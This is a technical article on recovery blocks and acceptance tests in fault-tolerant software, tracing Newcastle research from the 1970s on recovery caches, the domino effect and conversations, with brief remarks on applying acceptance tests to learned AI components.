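# Recovery blocks and acceptance tests, in fault-tolerant software and for AI components

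## What a recovery block is

A recovery block is a way of building part of a program so that the program can keep working despite mistakes in its own code. The programmer supplies two or more modules, called alternates, that can each do the job, and one check on the result, called the acceptance test. The system saves its state and runs the first alternate, called the primary. If the result passes the acceptance test, the program continues; otherwise, the system returns to the saved state and runs another alternate.

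The idea originated at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne in the 1970s. Horning, Lauer and colleagues described the method in 1974 in *A Program Structure for Error Detection and Recovery*. One of them, Brian Randell, explained the reasoning a year later in an article that De Florio (2016), in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, calls a classic. In the reprint, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, Randell (1978) aims the method at errors caused by leftover design mistakes, particularly in system software, and not just at occasional hardware malfunctions.

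Engineers had long protected hardware with identical spares that take over when a part wears out. That does not work for a design mistake, because a second copy of a program has the same bug and fails on the same input. Randell, quoted by De Florio, said that software needs "redundancy of design", meaning spares that do the same job in a different way. This raises two questions that have persisted, including in the method's later use around AI components: how good the acceptance test must be, and how independent the test and the alternates must be of the module they back up.

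### Fault, error and failure

"Failure", "error" and "fault" have strict meanings in this field. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, bases its definitions on the specification, which states the service a system should provide. A failure is an event in which the system does not deliver that service. An error is a wrong item in the system's internal state that can lead to a failure through ordinary further processing. A fault is whatever caused the error, such as a worn-out component or a bug in a program.

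Suppose a payroll program has a bug that drops overtime for the last employee on the list. The bug is the fault. When the program runs, it writes a wrong total to the database, and that total is the error. The failure occurs when the employee receives the wrong pay. A recovery block acts in the time between the error and the failure.

A fault can also remain in a program for years without having any effect. De Florio and Blondia (2015), in *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance*, call such a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it. They distinguish systematic design faults, which produce the same error whenever the same input and starting state recur, from elusive ones, which depend on subtle combinations of state and environment. Running the same module again may get past an elusive fault, and Smith and Maguire, in *Choices in the Design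 of a Language Pre-Processor for Specifying Redundancy*, gave programmers a keyword for doing this. Only a different module can help with a systematic fault.

Repairing a fault is different from repairing an error. In Melliar-Smith's database example, engineers repair the fault by replacing the bad program and the error by correcting the data. A system can often stay in service with the fault still in place, as long as something removes the errors. Recovery blocks remove only the errors, so the fault remains until a programmer finds and fixes it.

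### Going back instead of repairing

A system can recover from an error in two ways. In forward recovery, it tries to correct its present state. In backward recovery, it returns to an earlier state, the recovery point, which its designers hope is free of errors. Randell, Lee and Treleaven contrast the two sharply in *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design*. In the payroll case, forward recovery would mean finding and correcting the wrong total, while backward recovery would mean restoring the whole database to its state before the run.

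Forward recovery depends on knowing what went wrong. Nobody knows this for a design fault, because the designers would have removed any mistake they had foreseen. Melliar-Smith holds that the only safe assumption about a module with a design fault is that it may do anything, including producing plausible results that are subtly misleading. Backward recovery can handle such a fault without diagnosing it, because the system discards everything the faulty module did, harmless or not.

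Everything inside a recovery block must be reversible. A program can restore a variable but cannot undo printing a page, so Shrivastava and Akinpelu (1985), in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*, advise programmers to keep input and output operations outside the block. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, describe the basic scheme as a strategy for isolated processes, since a process that has passed data to others cannot be rolled back without rolling them back too.

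### The structure, step by step

The Newcastle notation reads almost as English:

```
ensure    <acceptance test>
by        <primary>
else by   <second alternate>
else by   <third alternate>
else error
```

The system executes it as follows.

1. On entering the block, it establishes a recovery point. (It need not copy everything; it can save the old value of a variable just before an alternate first changes it.)
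2. It runs the primary.
3. It evaluates the acceptance test, a true-or-false expression that changes nothing itself. If the value is true, the system ignores the remaining alternates and goes on to the statement after the block.
4. If the value is false, the system restores the saved state, runs the next alternate and applies the same test. It does likewise if an alternate never reaches the test, for instance because it divides by zero or overruns a time limit.
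5. If the last alternate fails too, the whole block has failed, and the system reports an error to whatever block encloses this one.

Every alternate starts from the same state, so its designer does not need to know about the other alternates or clean up after them. Randell and colleagues therefore recommend designing the alternates independently. The author of the surrounding program does not need to know which alternate supplied the result. The next time the program reaches the block, it tries the primary first again, because the new input is presumed to differ from the one that caused the failure. An error log records the incident for later human review.

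A recovery block uses the same acceptance test for all its alternates. The test can refer only to variables accessible to the surrounding program, because an alternate's private working variables are discarded when the alternate finishes. But it can compare a variable's new value with its value on entry to the block, and many useful tests depend on that comparison.

Recovery blocks can be nested. Suppose the primary of an outer block A contains an inner block B with three alternates. If all three fail B's test, A's primary has failed, even though A's own test has not yet run. The system goes back to the state before A began and starts A's second alternate. If B's test accepts a result, the program can no longer go back to the start of B alone. If that result later turns out to be wrong, the program must go back to the start of A and lose all the work done since then.

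### A sort that passes and is wrong

Melliar-Smith illustrates the scheme with a program that sorts a list S:

```
ensure    sorted(S) and sum(S) = sum(prior S)   -- the acceptance test
by        quickersort(S)                        -- the primary
else by   quicksort(S)                          -- another fast method
else by   bubblesort(S)                         -- slow but simple
else error
```

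The word "prior" stands for the value of S on entry to the block. The test checks that the items are in order and add up to the same total as before, but not that they are the same items. *Test Precisely and Concretely*, a short essay for programmers in the collection 97 Things Every X Should Know, gives the condition for a complete test, which is that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input. Melliar-Smith left out the permutation check to save computation. With comparisons alone, this check takes about as much work in general as sorting the list again.

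The test saves work by checking only the order and sum of the items, so it can pass a wrong result. For example, if a faulty primary receives the list 3, 1, 2 and returns 2, 2, 2, the test passes the result even though the 3 and the 1 are missing. No item is smaller than the one before it, and the items still add up to 6.

The essay in 97 Things Every X Should Know reports a real bug, caught before release, that filled the entire output with the first element of the input. On the list 3, 1, 2, the bug would give 3, 3, 3, and the sum check would catch it because the output adds up to 9 instead of 6. On 2, 3, 1, it would give 2, 2, 2 and pass. The sum check misses the bug whenever the first element equals the average of the list, so it is a fairly good test for this bug but not a safe one.

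The same test can also reject a correctly sorted list. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds after every addition, so adding the list 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 from left to right gives 0.6 before the sort and 0.6000000000000001 after it. Because the totals differ, the test rejects the result. The other two alternates then produce the same correct list, and the test rejects it each time, so the block fails even though all three alternates sorted correctly.

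A false acceptance occurs when the test passes a wrong result, and the rate *g* is the share of wrong results it passes. A false rejection occurs when the test rejects a correct result, and the rate *r* is the share of correct results it rejects. If the alternates produce 100 wrong results and the test passes 5 of them, *g* is 0.05, regardless of how many correct results they produce. Both rates depend on the test, the mistakes the alternates make, and the inputs that arrive.

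The system records each false rejection in the error log, where, as Melliar-Smith points out, a programmer can find it and fix the test. A false acceptance is much harder to track down because the system detects no error and so logs nothing.

An acceptance test is itself a program and can have bugs of its own. Smith and Maguire give a block that computes a square root by Newton's method and, if that fails, by bisection, a slower method that repeatedly halves an interval. The test squares the answer *y* and compares it with the original number *x*, allowing a small relative error:

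(*y*² − *x*) / *x* < 0.00001

This tolerance avoids the rounding problem in the sort example. But the formula as printed has no absolute value around the left-hand side, so every answer that is too small passes. For *x* = 9 and the wrong answer *y* = 1, the left-hand side is −8/9, which is less than 0.00001, and the test passes. An answer of 4 fails, as it should. Specialists in fault tolerance wrote this one-line test, which suggests that even a simple test needs a lot of care.

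### Acceptable, not necessarily correct

The sort test is meant to establish that the surrounding program can safely continue with the result. Melliar-Smith states that the test need not check correctness in any formal sense. The designer decides how strict to make it, and ideally it covers every part of the specification on which the surrounding program depends. A result of 2, 2, 2 is acceptable if that program only needs the total of the list, but not if it goes on to print the names of the people to whom the numbers belong.

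This latitude allows an alternate to provide a poorer service than the primary, as long as the service is still usable. Randell and colleagues give a small example in which the test checks only that some stored data are still valid. The primary applies a fast update, and the next alternate applies a slower but more reliable one. The last alternate leaves the data unchanged and issues a warning that it has not applied the update.

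Melliar-Smith gives a longer series of alternates of this kind. The task is to add an item to a sequence, and the test checks only that a consistent sequence exists afterwards. The first two alternates add the item by different methods. If both fail, the third leaves the sequence unchanged and warns that the item is lost. The fourth discards the old sequence and starts a new one containing the item. The fifth leaves an empty sequence and warns that everything is lost. He also suggests using earlier releases of the primary as inexpensive alternates, which may do less but have a record of service.

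Including poorer alternates weakens the acceptance test. Since one test serves them all, it must be lenient enough to pass the worst of them. In the sequence example, the test has to accept an empty sequence, or the last alternate could never succeed. But then a faulty primary that accidentally wiped the sequence would also pass, without any warning. Shrivastava and Akinpelu identify this problem and propose that the programmer put a second, stricter check inside the primary itself. If the primary fails that check, the system moves on to the next alternate. The lenient test at the head of the block still applies to the primary and every alternate.

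### Voting instead of testing

The best-known rival method is N-version programming, which De Florio credits to Algirdas Avižienis. The system runs several versions of a program on the same input and votes on their outputs. This method needs no acceptance test, and a single bad version causes no delay because the other answers are already available. But every version has to run every time, whereas a recovery block normally runs only its primary. The outputs must also be comparable, because a version designed to give a poorer answer would lose the vote, and good answers that differ in the last decimal place could split it. Both methods rely on design diversity, which means building the versions differently so that they fail on different inputs. Both are also exposed to common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail together for the same reason. If most versions share a misunderstanding,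 they will outvote one that is right. In a recovery block, alternates that share a misunderstanding will all fail the test, or all pass it if whoever wrote the test shares the misunderstanding too.

### When there is no complete specification

Melliar-Smith compared recovery blocks with two older ways to make software reliable, testing before release and mathematical proof. Recovery blocks assume that the acceptance test recognises errors, that the recovery mechanism works, and that the alternates are independent of one another and of the test. He considered independence the most doubtful of these assumptions. He found that all three methods shared only the assumption that the specification is correct. If the specification for the sort calls for ascending order but the user wanted descending order, all three alternates will sort the list the wrong way and the result will pass the acceptance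 test.

A learned model usually has no complete specification. Its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The full condition for a sort fits in one line, but nobody can write a condition on pixel brightness that is true of exactly those pictures that contain a pedestrian. An image classifier is instead trained on a large set of labelled pictures. These stand in for a specification, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to collect, and a new picture from the camera has no label. An acceptance test for the classifier must therefore rely on partial checks, such as whether a pedestrian has vanished from one video frame to the next, or on a second learned model, which may have learned the same mistakes. The older theory offers limited help. Randell and colleagues maintain that nothing can be said about a system's reliability without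 an authoritative specification, and this objection applies to a pedestrian detector. Melliar-Smith excluded "intelligent" systems, those able to determine their own goals and algorithms, from his definitions because nobody yet understood them well enough to discuss their reliability. His exclusion does not strictly apply to a pedestrian detector, which does not choose its own goals.

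## 1971–1978: how the program's state is restored

A recovery block can return to an earlier state only if that state has been saved, and much of the early work at Newcastle went into the mechanisms for saving it. Verhofstad (1977), in *The Construction of Recoverable Multi-Level Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the group, listed the project's main results to that point: the recovery block scheme itself, a machine design that restored a program's variables automatically, and some techniques, "rather limited at present", for systems with concurrent processes.

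### From spare parts to design mistakes

In the Archives of IT interview *Professor Brian Randall* [sic] (2018), Randell recalls that the project began when the Science Research Council, a British funding body, wrote to ask why Newcastle never applied to it for money. By the end of that morning, he and his colleague Jim Eve had planned a project on reliability that called for three or four computers and several research staff. The council instead offered a small grant, mainly for travel, so that they could survey the state of the art. Randell used the resulting report to satisfy the council, as his invited talk at the 1971 congress of the International Federation for Information Processing, and to support a new application, which succeeded.

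Randell names the NATO conferences on software engineering as probably the strongest influence on his thinking. Xu (1999), in *Fault-Tolerant Software*, traces the talk of a "software crisis" to these meetings, held in 1968 and 1969. Randell had picked up a related habit earlier, while writing programs for the KDF9, a British computer whose arithmetic unit had a sixteen-word store. If a loop left one stray item there on each pass, the store eventually overflowed and the program halted at some arbitrary point. Randell and his colleagues added a check inside the loop that the store was empty. Like an acceptance test, the check could detect the error without anyone knowing which instruction had caused it, but it had no alternate to fall back on, so it could only report the problem.

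Fault tolerance at the time mostly concerned hardware. A later article, *Software fault tolerance*, dates the first defences against physical faults to the computers of the 1940s and the general concept to 1967. In their 1978 survey, Randell and colleagues argued that most fault-tolerant designs rested on three assumptions: that the system's algorithms were correct, that the designers knew every way a component could fail, and that they had foreseen every interaction between the system and its surroundings. An engineer can list the ways a memory chip fails but cannot list the mistakes in a large operating system.

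Programmers usually tried to remove mistakes from a program before release. Verhofstad reviewed the methods for doing this and found that none could guarantee a large program was correct. Even small programs that had apparently been proved correct had turned out to contain errors. He also noted that a correct program could fail because of an operator, a mechanical defect or another program on the same machine. He treated fault tolerance as an addition to careful programming, not a replacement.

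In 1974, Horning and colleagues described the program structure and a mechanism that saved restart information automatically, with overhead they believed to be tolerable. They cited work on backtracking, in which a program searching for a solution returns to an earlier choice and tries another. Randell and Xu credit the 1975 article with introducing recovery blocks, although the essentials were already in the 1974 paper. The newer part of the 1975 article dealt with processes that exchange information, and what happens to the others when one has to return to an earlier state.

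### The recovery cache

*Computer systems* (Randell, Kerr and colleagues, 1979), the American patent on the Newcastle mechanism, proposes a recovery cache, a separate store that receives the old value of a variable only when the program is about to change it. The obvious alternative is to copy every variable on entry to each block, but the inventors call this extremely wasteful because many blocks change only a few variables. The British application dates from April 1974, and the inventors are Kerr and the four people who wrote that year's paper.

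The 1978 survey by Randell and colleagues describes the recovery cache as a compromise between checkpointing and an audit trail. Checkpointing requires the designer to know in advance everything that a process might change, which can mean copying all of its working storage. An audit trail records every change the process makes. If a program counts from 1 to 1,000, an audit trail holds 999 records of the counter and a recovery cache holds one.

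The cache stores the old values of non-local variables, meaning those that existed before the current block began. Variables created inside the block are local to it and vanish when it ends, so the program doesn't need their old values. Each variable in main memory has a one-bit flag that shows whether the cache already holds the variable's old value for the current block.

1. On entry to a block, it opens a new region in the cache and clears the flags.
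2. Before the program changes a non-local variable, it looks at the flag. If the flag is clear, it copies the variable's address and present value into the region and sets the flag. If the flag is set, it saves nothing, because it already has the value from the start of the block.
3. If the acceptance test fails, it writes the saved values back and discards the local variables.
4. If the test passes, it keeps the new values. It cannot simply throw away the old ones, because an enclosing block may still fail and need them. It moves each old value into the enclosing block's region, unless that region already holds an earlier value of the same variable or the variable is local to the enclosing block. If there is no enclosing block, it discards them all.

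The patent's example has two nested blocks, an outer block I and an inner block II. The variable N exists before block I begins. Block I creates M, and block II creates J.

| Step | Current values | Saved for I | Saved for II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before block I | N = 1 | | |
| Enter I and create M | N = 1, M = 2 | | |
| Set N to 3 | N = 3, M = 2 | N was 1 | |
| Enter II and create J | N = 3, M = 2, J = 3 | N was 1 | |
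| Set M to 4 | N = 3, M = 4, J = 3 | N was 1 | M was 2 |
| Set N to M + 1 | N = 5, M = 4, J = 3 | N was 1 | M was 2, N was 3 |
| Set M to 6 | N = 5, M = 6, J = 3 | N was 1 | M was 2, N was 3 |
| II passes its test | N = 5, M = 6 | N was 1 | |
| I fails its test | N = 1 | | |

Block II changes M twice, but the cache keeps only 2, the value M had when block II began. Once block II has passed, that 2 is no longer needed, because M will no longer exist if block I fails. The 3 saved for N is not needed either, because block I would have to restore N to 1, and that value is already saved. When block I fails, N is restored to 1, as though neither block had run.

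If II had failed instead, the mechanism would have restored M to 2 and N to 3 and then run II's next alternate. The other half of step 4 would apply if block I had not changed N before entering II. The only record of N's original value, 1, would then be in II's region, and the mechanism would have to move it into I's region when II passed so that block I could still restore N.

### Testing the machinery

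*Recovery Blocks in Action* (Anderson and Kerr, 1976) describes a prototype with a new version of the cache. Anderson and Kerr proposed a computer architecture that included the cache and could also detect corrupted code and data. They ran programs containing recovery blocks on an emulator, a program that imitates the proposed machine, and deliberately tried to corrupt the system. This tested the mechanisms for detecting and undoing damage. However, deliberate damage is not a fair sample of programmers' accidental mistakes, so it provides little evidence of how often an acceptance test would pass a wrong result in practice. The emulator also could not be used to measure how fast the finished hardware would run. The first evidence from a realistic application came from a trial on naval command software in the 1980s.

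*A Reconsideration of the Recovery Block Scheme* (Lee, 1978) examined a "standard set of questions" that people kept asking the group about how to implement the scheme and how useful it was. Speed is a concern because the mechanism must check a flag whenever a program changes a non-local variable. In *A Recovery Cache for the PDP-11*, Lee, Ghani and Heron (1979) designed hardware to do this work for an existing minicomputer. The cache ran at the same time as the computer, to slow it down as little as possible.

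Files were harder to restore than the simple variables, such as integers, that the group had mainly dealt with, because a filing system's indexes and directories must stay consistent with its files. Verhofstad built a working system with recoverable files. He concluded that making everything recoverable would be inefficient and inflexible, and that a system should offer programmers both recoverable and unrecoverable types of data. The programmer would then have to know which parts of the state the system would restore after a failed test.

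The saved state can also be damaged. Verhofstad describes a disk crash that destroys both the data and the information needed to recover them. Keeping the recovery data on a separate device helps, but the machinery that writes to that device can also fail. A designer can keep adding recovery data for the recovery data, but at some point has to trust the last copy. The saved state therefore needs to be independent of the block's other parts, as the alternates and the test do. If a faulty alternate can overwrite the cache, the system may restore the wrong values even if the acceptance test correctly rejects the alternate's result.

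Verhofstad mostly did not address how to write good acceptance tests. He remarked that hardly anyone had yet worked on designing tests that run inside a program to check its results. The group had a method for restoring a program's state before it had a comparable one for deciding when to restore it.

### The domino effect

The recovery cache restores one process at a time, which is not enough once processes have exchanged information. Suppose a stock-control process sends a billing process a message that an item has shipped, then returns to its state before the message. Billing is now acting on a message that stock control has no record of sending. If billing instead returns to its state before the message, it loses the message, and stock control will not send it again. In either case, both processes have to return to a point before the exchange.

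Problems arise when two processes that exchange information have saved their states at different times. In the timeline below, S marks a saved state and x marks an exchange between the processes.

```
minute     0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9
stock      S    x         x    S    x         x    S
billing    S    x    S    x         x    S    x         error
```

Billing detects an error at minute 9 and returns to the state it saved at minute 6. This undoes the exchange at minute 7, so stock control must go back too. Its state from minute 8 is too recent, so it returns to the one from minute 4. That undoes the exchange at minute 5, which sends billing back to its state from minute 2. Undoing the exchange at minute 3 then sends stock control back to the start, and undoing the exchange at minute 1 sends billing there as well. Each process had saved two states since the start, but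 neither could resume from them.

If stock control had detected the error, it would have returned to minute 8 without disturbing billing, because the two had exchanged nothing since then. How much work is lost depends on which process fails and on the order of events. Randell called a chain of rollbacks between processes the domino effect. Randell and colleagues illustrate it with three processes, each with three recovery points after a common start. If process 1 fails, it alone returns to its latest recovery point. If process 2 fails, it returns to its latest recovery point and forces process 1 back to its second. If process 3 fails, all three must return to the start.

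Saving states more often does not necessarily help. The processes need a recovery line, which is a set of saved states that fit together. No two of the processes may have exchanged information between the times they saved those states, and none may have exchanged information with anything outside the group since. In the timeline, the states from minutes 4 and 6 do not form a recovery line because the processes exchanged information at minute 5. If billing has to go back, the only recovery line available is the common start. Without a common start there might be no recovery line at all, and Randell and colleagues call a process in that position "out of control".

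A system that searches for a recovery line after an error needs a record of all the information that has passed, or might have passed, between processes. The search is difficult because other processes may keep running, and new faults may occur, before it finishes. Shin and Lee (1984), in *Evaluation of Error Recovery Blocks Used for Cooperating Processes*, later wrote that letting each process choose its own recovery points gives it the most autonomy but puts no limit on how far it may have to roll back after an error.

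### Conversations

Randell's solution in 1975 was to plan the recovery lines in advance. Processes that need to exchange information enter a conversation, which works like a recovery block shared by several processes. Each process saves its state on entry, and while inside, the processes may communicate only with one another. At the end, each must pass its acceptance test, and none may leave until all have passed. If one fails, they all return to the states they saved on entry and try their next alternates.

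Suppose stock control and billing divide the same period into three conversations, starting at minutes 0, 2 and 6. Every exchange now falls inside a conversation. When billing detects its error at minute 9, both processes return to minute 6 and lose three minutes of work instead of nine.

This limit on the damage depends on the acceptance tests. Suppose the error arose at minute 4 and the tests at minute 6 failed to detect it. Both processes would then have discarded their states from minute 2, and the state saved at minute 6 would contain the error. Going back to minute 6 would restore the error, so the alternates would start from bad data. A longer conversation, or another one enclosing these, would keep an older state available, but the processes would lose more work whenever something went wrong. Keeping older states is more worthwhile when the false acceptance rate *g* is higher.

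Conversations also require programmers to decide beforehand which processes will need to communicate and for how long. Programmers must then line up the beginnings and ends of recovery blocks in programs that may otherwise be largely unrelated. A process that finishes early has to wait for the slowest. If stock control passes its test but billing fails, stock control still has to discard its results and repeat the work. If one process never reaches the end of the conversation, the others wait indefinitely unless a time limit forces a failure.

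Randell and colleagues much preferred planned recovery lines to searching for one after an error, provided that the designers could accept the waiting. But they acknowledged that some systems would have too few planned lines and would have to use the riskier search.

Verhofstad distinguishes processes that must cooperate from those that merely use the same data and could run separately. The latter don't need a conversation, because a lock that keeps one process away from the data until another has finished will prevent any exchange between them. Marshall (1980), in *An Error Recovery Scheme for Concurrent Processes*, modified the recovery cache so that it both saved old values and locked the resources concerned. He used it to support atomic actions, which are groups of operations that exchange no information with the rest of the system until they end. A conversation is one way of organising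 such an action among several processes.

### Effects that no cache can reverse

A conversation can include only processes that can return to an earlier state, which rules out a customer who has already received a bill. A small program can avoid this problem by following the advice to keep input and output outside recovery blocks, but a system that waits until it is certain of its results may never deliver any.

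Randell and colleagues use the word commitment for the moment when a recovery line ceases to exist. A commitment can be deliberate, as when a file-processing system keeps only the two previous generations of a file (the father and the grandfather) and discards older ones to save space. A process also commits itself when it passes information to another process that does not share its latest recovery line, if there is no way to compensate for the message afterwards. A commitment can also happen by accident, when something damages a saved state. This is the most insidious of the three because nobody may notice the damage until the system needs that state.

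Where going back is impossible, the system may be able to compensate by sending information that corrects what it sent before. If billing has charged a customer twice, a refund corrects the account, but the customer has still seen the mistake and may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. Randell and colleagues class compensation as forward recovery, which requires identifying what went wrong. Billing cannot refund the right amount, for example, unless the size of the overcharge is known. The same limit applies to an AI agent that has already sent an email.

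Some messages need no compensation. If a process reports its progress to a monitor that accepts any plausible figure, it does not matter if the process later rolls back and the figure becomes untrue. But the system cannot identify which messages recipients treat this way, so someone has to mark them as insignificant.

When a database returns to an earlier state, it loses the requests that users have made since then, and the users may not be willing to type them in again. Some database systems of the 1970s kept copies of those requests in an audit trail and processed them again after restoring the earlier state. But if one of the requests caused the error, running it through the same program again may repeat the error.

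Output can sometimes be delayed so that it can still be undone. Verhofstad discusses a recoverable line-printer manager built on top of his recoverable filing system. Until a page is printed, it is held in a recoverable file and can be discarded if an acceptance test fails. The delay allows more time for the test to detect an error, but it does not make a weak test better at detecting one.

### How far the ideas spread

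Fifty years after the 1975 article, Randell and Xu offer only a "tentative assessment" of this research's influence, and their earlier writing gives reason for caution. In his 1999 thesis, Xu reported that researchers had studied conversations thoroughly, but that the practice was not well established for most real systems with concurrent processes. He saw a general consensus that software fault tolerance could improve reliability if used properly, but found it hard to know by how much, or whether the improvement would be enough for critical systems. *Design Fault Tolerance*, an earlier personal retrospective by Randell, had also discussed the problem of assessing whether the benefit justified the cost.

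Randell told Archives of IT in 2018 that the contribution he was proudest of was the Newcastle Connection, rather than recovery blocks. The Newcastle Connection was software that joined separate computers into a single distributed system. It attracted visitors from Bell Labs, but lost its market when Sun Microsystems began giving away a simpler product that shared only files. He also thought industry typically worried about dependability only after realising it already depended on something, and he named AI and machine learning among the current examples.

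## 1976–1983: how acceptance tests are written and what they can achieve

Programs that steer a moving vehicle were an early target for recovery blocks, because nobody can stop them halfway to fix a bug. In 1976, Hecht's *Fault-Tolerant Software for Real-Time Applications* sketched routines for navigation, which works out where the vehicle is, and attitude control, which keeps it pointing the right way. Hecht wanted the error detection to be as independent as possible of the code it protects. He had no data on how often software failed, so he ran a reliability model on hypothetical failure rates and found that recovery blocks could make the computer much less sensitive to software errors. He saw the extra code's memory use as the obstacle, but expected it to become insignificant.

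Hecht returned to acceptance tests in *Fault-Tolerant Software* (1979), which treats them as a critical feature of recovery blocks and presents several techniques for constructing them.

### Kinds of check

By the early 1980s, programmers had a stock of checks that could run inside a program. *Study of Fault-Tolerant Software Technology* (Slivinski, Broglio and colleagues, 1984), a survey for NASA, lists most of them. For each check, the table gives an invented flight example and a wrong result that the check would miss.

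| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | An attitude routine is stuck in a loop and gives no answer. | A wrong answer arrives on time. |
| Range | The calculated latitude is 95 degrees. | The latitude is wrong by 2 degrees. |
| Rate of change | The position jumps 40 miles in a second. | The position drifts a few feet further off every second. |
| Inverse calculation | Working back from the calculated position gives a distance of 60 miles to a radio station, but the receiver measured 50. | The program has used the coordinates of the wrong station throughout. |
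| Fixed mathematical relation | The squares of the three cosines that describe where the nose points add up to 1.2 instead of 1. | All three cosines have the wrong sign, so the nose appears to point backwards. |

A time limit can be enforced without knowing anything about the answer, and Slivinski and colleagues report that Hecht thought a mechanism of this kind necessary for real-time work. They also describe the deadline mechanism, a 1979 scheme in which the clock replaces the acceptance test. The programmer supplies a full algorithm and a simpler one with a known running time, and a scheduler makes sure that one of them finishes before the deadline.

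The other checks in the table rely on the designer's knowledge of the problem. Range and rate limits come from geography and what the vehicle can physically do, so they are easy to apply and fairly independent of the program's logic, though they are loose. An inverse calculation is usually tighter, but it can reuse the original calculation's wrong data, as in the example of the wrong station.

Hitt and Prater (1987), in *Navigation Recovery Block Design Description*, worked out a complete example for the American aviation regulator. Their program calculates an aircraft's position using its distance and bearing from a radio station, and its velocity using airspeed, pitch and heading. The acceptance test calculates the velocity a second way, by dividing the change in position by the time between two readings. If the two velocities agree, Hitt and Prater assume all the navigation software in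 the block is correct.

The velocity check doesn't use the separate equations for latitude and longitude, so it would miss a mistake in them. The test can also reject a correct result. Airspeed is measured relative to the air, while a change in position gives speed over the ground, and the equations leave out the wind. In a crosswind of 30 miles per hour, the two velocities differ by about that much even when the code is correct. If a designer widened the tolerance to allow for wind, the test would also accept a velocity that was wrong by 25 miles per hour because of a bug.

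The two alternates in this design use the same equations, but Hitt and Prater had one take its sines and cosines from a library and the other calculate them from a series. This difference gives little protection, as their worked example shows. The calculated latitude and longitude correctly put the aircraft 50 nautical miles northeast of Albuquerque, but the separate north and west components put it about 35 miles west and 35 miles south of the station, because the printed equations swap the two components.

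Suppose a programmer followed those equations exactly, and the aircraft flew northeast, straight away from the station, at 200 miles per hour in still air. Its airspeed and heading would give an east-west velocity of 141 miles per hour towards the east, but its change in position would give 141 towards the west. The test is independent enough to catch this error, so it would rightly reject the primary's result. But the second alternate would repeat the error because it is not independent enough to correct it. The test would reject that result too, and the navigation software would fail.

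### How much a test should cost

Melliar-Smith repeats the Newcastle view that a result need only be acceptable, but he argues against it later in the same report. He writes that worry about cost had encouraged people to settle for acceptability, an inclination he calls "regrettable" because the reliability of the system depends largely on the quality of the test. One suggestion was that a test should cost 10 percent as much as the main calculation, but he thinks this is probably optimistic and expects the two costs to be comparable in general.

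Acceptance tests can reasonably be kept light on computation. The test runs every time, even when nothing is wrong, so one that takes as much computation as the calculation it checks roughly doubles the work. A long test also has more room for bugs of its own. *Software fault tolerance*, a memorandum that Simcox wrote in 1988 for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, recommends tests that are short, simple and smaller than the modules they check.

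Poorer alternates also need a lenient test, as in Simcox's example of a recovery block that tracks aircraft by radar. The primary uses a Kalman filter, which weighs each new radar reading by its estimated uncertainty. The next alternate uses a simpler filter with fixed weights, and the last uses dead reckoning, which projects the aircraft forward from its last known position and speed. A test that required the Kalman filter's accuracy would reject dead reckoning, the alternate most likely to be still working. But Simcox also reports growing interest in testing for correctness, since an unreliable test would undermine the scheme.

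Whether a longer-running test catches more errors was an open question. Grnarov, Arlat and Avižienis built a model in which the share of errors detected depends on the test's running time relative to the program's. Slivinski and colleagues find this somewhat intuitive but see no argument supporting it. The model also assumes that faults are as dense in the test as in the alternates. If so, a test that runs longer because it has more code also has more faults.

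### The heap, and the rule that nothing else may change

Melliar-Smith addressed the hardest case for his position, in which a full test takes far more computing than the calculation it checks. A heap stores items in layers so that no item is larger than the one above it. To insert a new item, a program places it at the bottom and swaps it upwards until the item above is at least as large. A heap of a million items has 20 layers, so an insertion takes about 20 comparisons at most. Checking that the whole heap is still in order takes almost a million comparisons, and checking that it still contains the right items takes more.

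He regarded this as typical of the cases where tests require too much computation. The test concerns a property of the entire data structure, while the operation touches only a small part. He proposed testing the operation instead. If the heap was in order before the insertion, and the insertion did exactly what its specification requires, the heap must be in order afterwards. He relied on a method by Flon, described in a report attached to his own, for showing that a property of the whole structure follows from the specifications of the individual operations. The test then needs to check only the items along the insertion path.

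This works only if the operation does nothing besides what it should. Take a heap with 9 at the top, 7 and 8 below it, and 3 and 5 below the 7. A faulty program inserts a 6 correctly under the 8 but also changes the 5 to a 4. The path from the 6 to the top is in order, so a test of that path passes. Even a test of the whole heap's order would miss the loss of the 5, since 4 is still smaller than 7.

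Melliar-Smith therefore required the test to confirm that no other element had changed, and saw that the recovery cache already lists everything the program has changed. In the example, the cache has entries for the place where the 6 went, the count of items, and the place that used to hold the 5. The test could mark each entry as it checks the corresponding value. At the end, one entry would remain unmarked, so the test would reject the result. The extra work depends on how much the program changed, not on the size of the heap. He noted that existing caches could have provided this facility but did not.

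With this rule, he saw little reason for a rigorous test to take significantly more work than the calculation. However, each test relies on the earlier ones having been correct. If one test misses a damaged item, later tests may never check that item again, because they examine only what later insertions change. A test of the whole heap would have another chance to find the damage each time it ran.

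### A model of undetected errors

To find out how much the quality of the test matters, Melliar-Smith calculates the probability that a wrong result leaves a set of nested recovery blocks undetected by any test. He assumes that each section of code creates an error with a very small probability *f*, and that each test has a false acceptance rate of *g*. Each alternate contains one section of code and *M* inner recovery blocks, and the blocks are nested *L* levels deep. He also assumes that the alternates are completely independent of one another and of the tests.

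An alternate at the deepest level contains only its own code. It produces an error with probability *f*, and the test misses it with probability *g*, so an undetected error comes out with probability *gf*. One level up, an error can come from the alternate's own code or from any of the *M* inner blocks. Its probability is about *f* + *Mgf*, and after the test it is

*g*(*f* + *Mgf*) = *gf*(1 + *gM*)

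Repeating the step up to the outermost level gives

*gf*(1 + *gM* + (*gM*)² + … + (*gM*)^(*L*−1))

Without tests or spare alternates, every error stays in the result, and the corresponding probability is

*f*(1 + *M* + *M*² + … + *M*^(*L*−1))

Both formulas are approximations that hold when errors are rare. Melliar-Smith found the exact equations too complex to solve easily, and he gave no numerical examples. He called the input data for such a model "purely conjectural" and intended the model for comparing designs, not for predicting the reliability of a real program.

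For illustration, let *f* be 0.0001, *g* be 0.1, *M* be 3 and *L* be 3. There are then 13 sections of code, one at the outer level, three in the middle and nine at the deepest level.

| Level | Sections of code | Tests an error must get past | Probability of an error without tests | Probability of an undetected error with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
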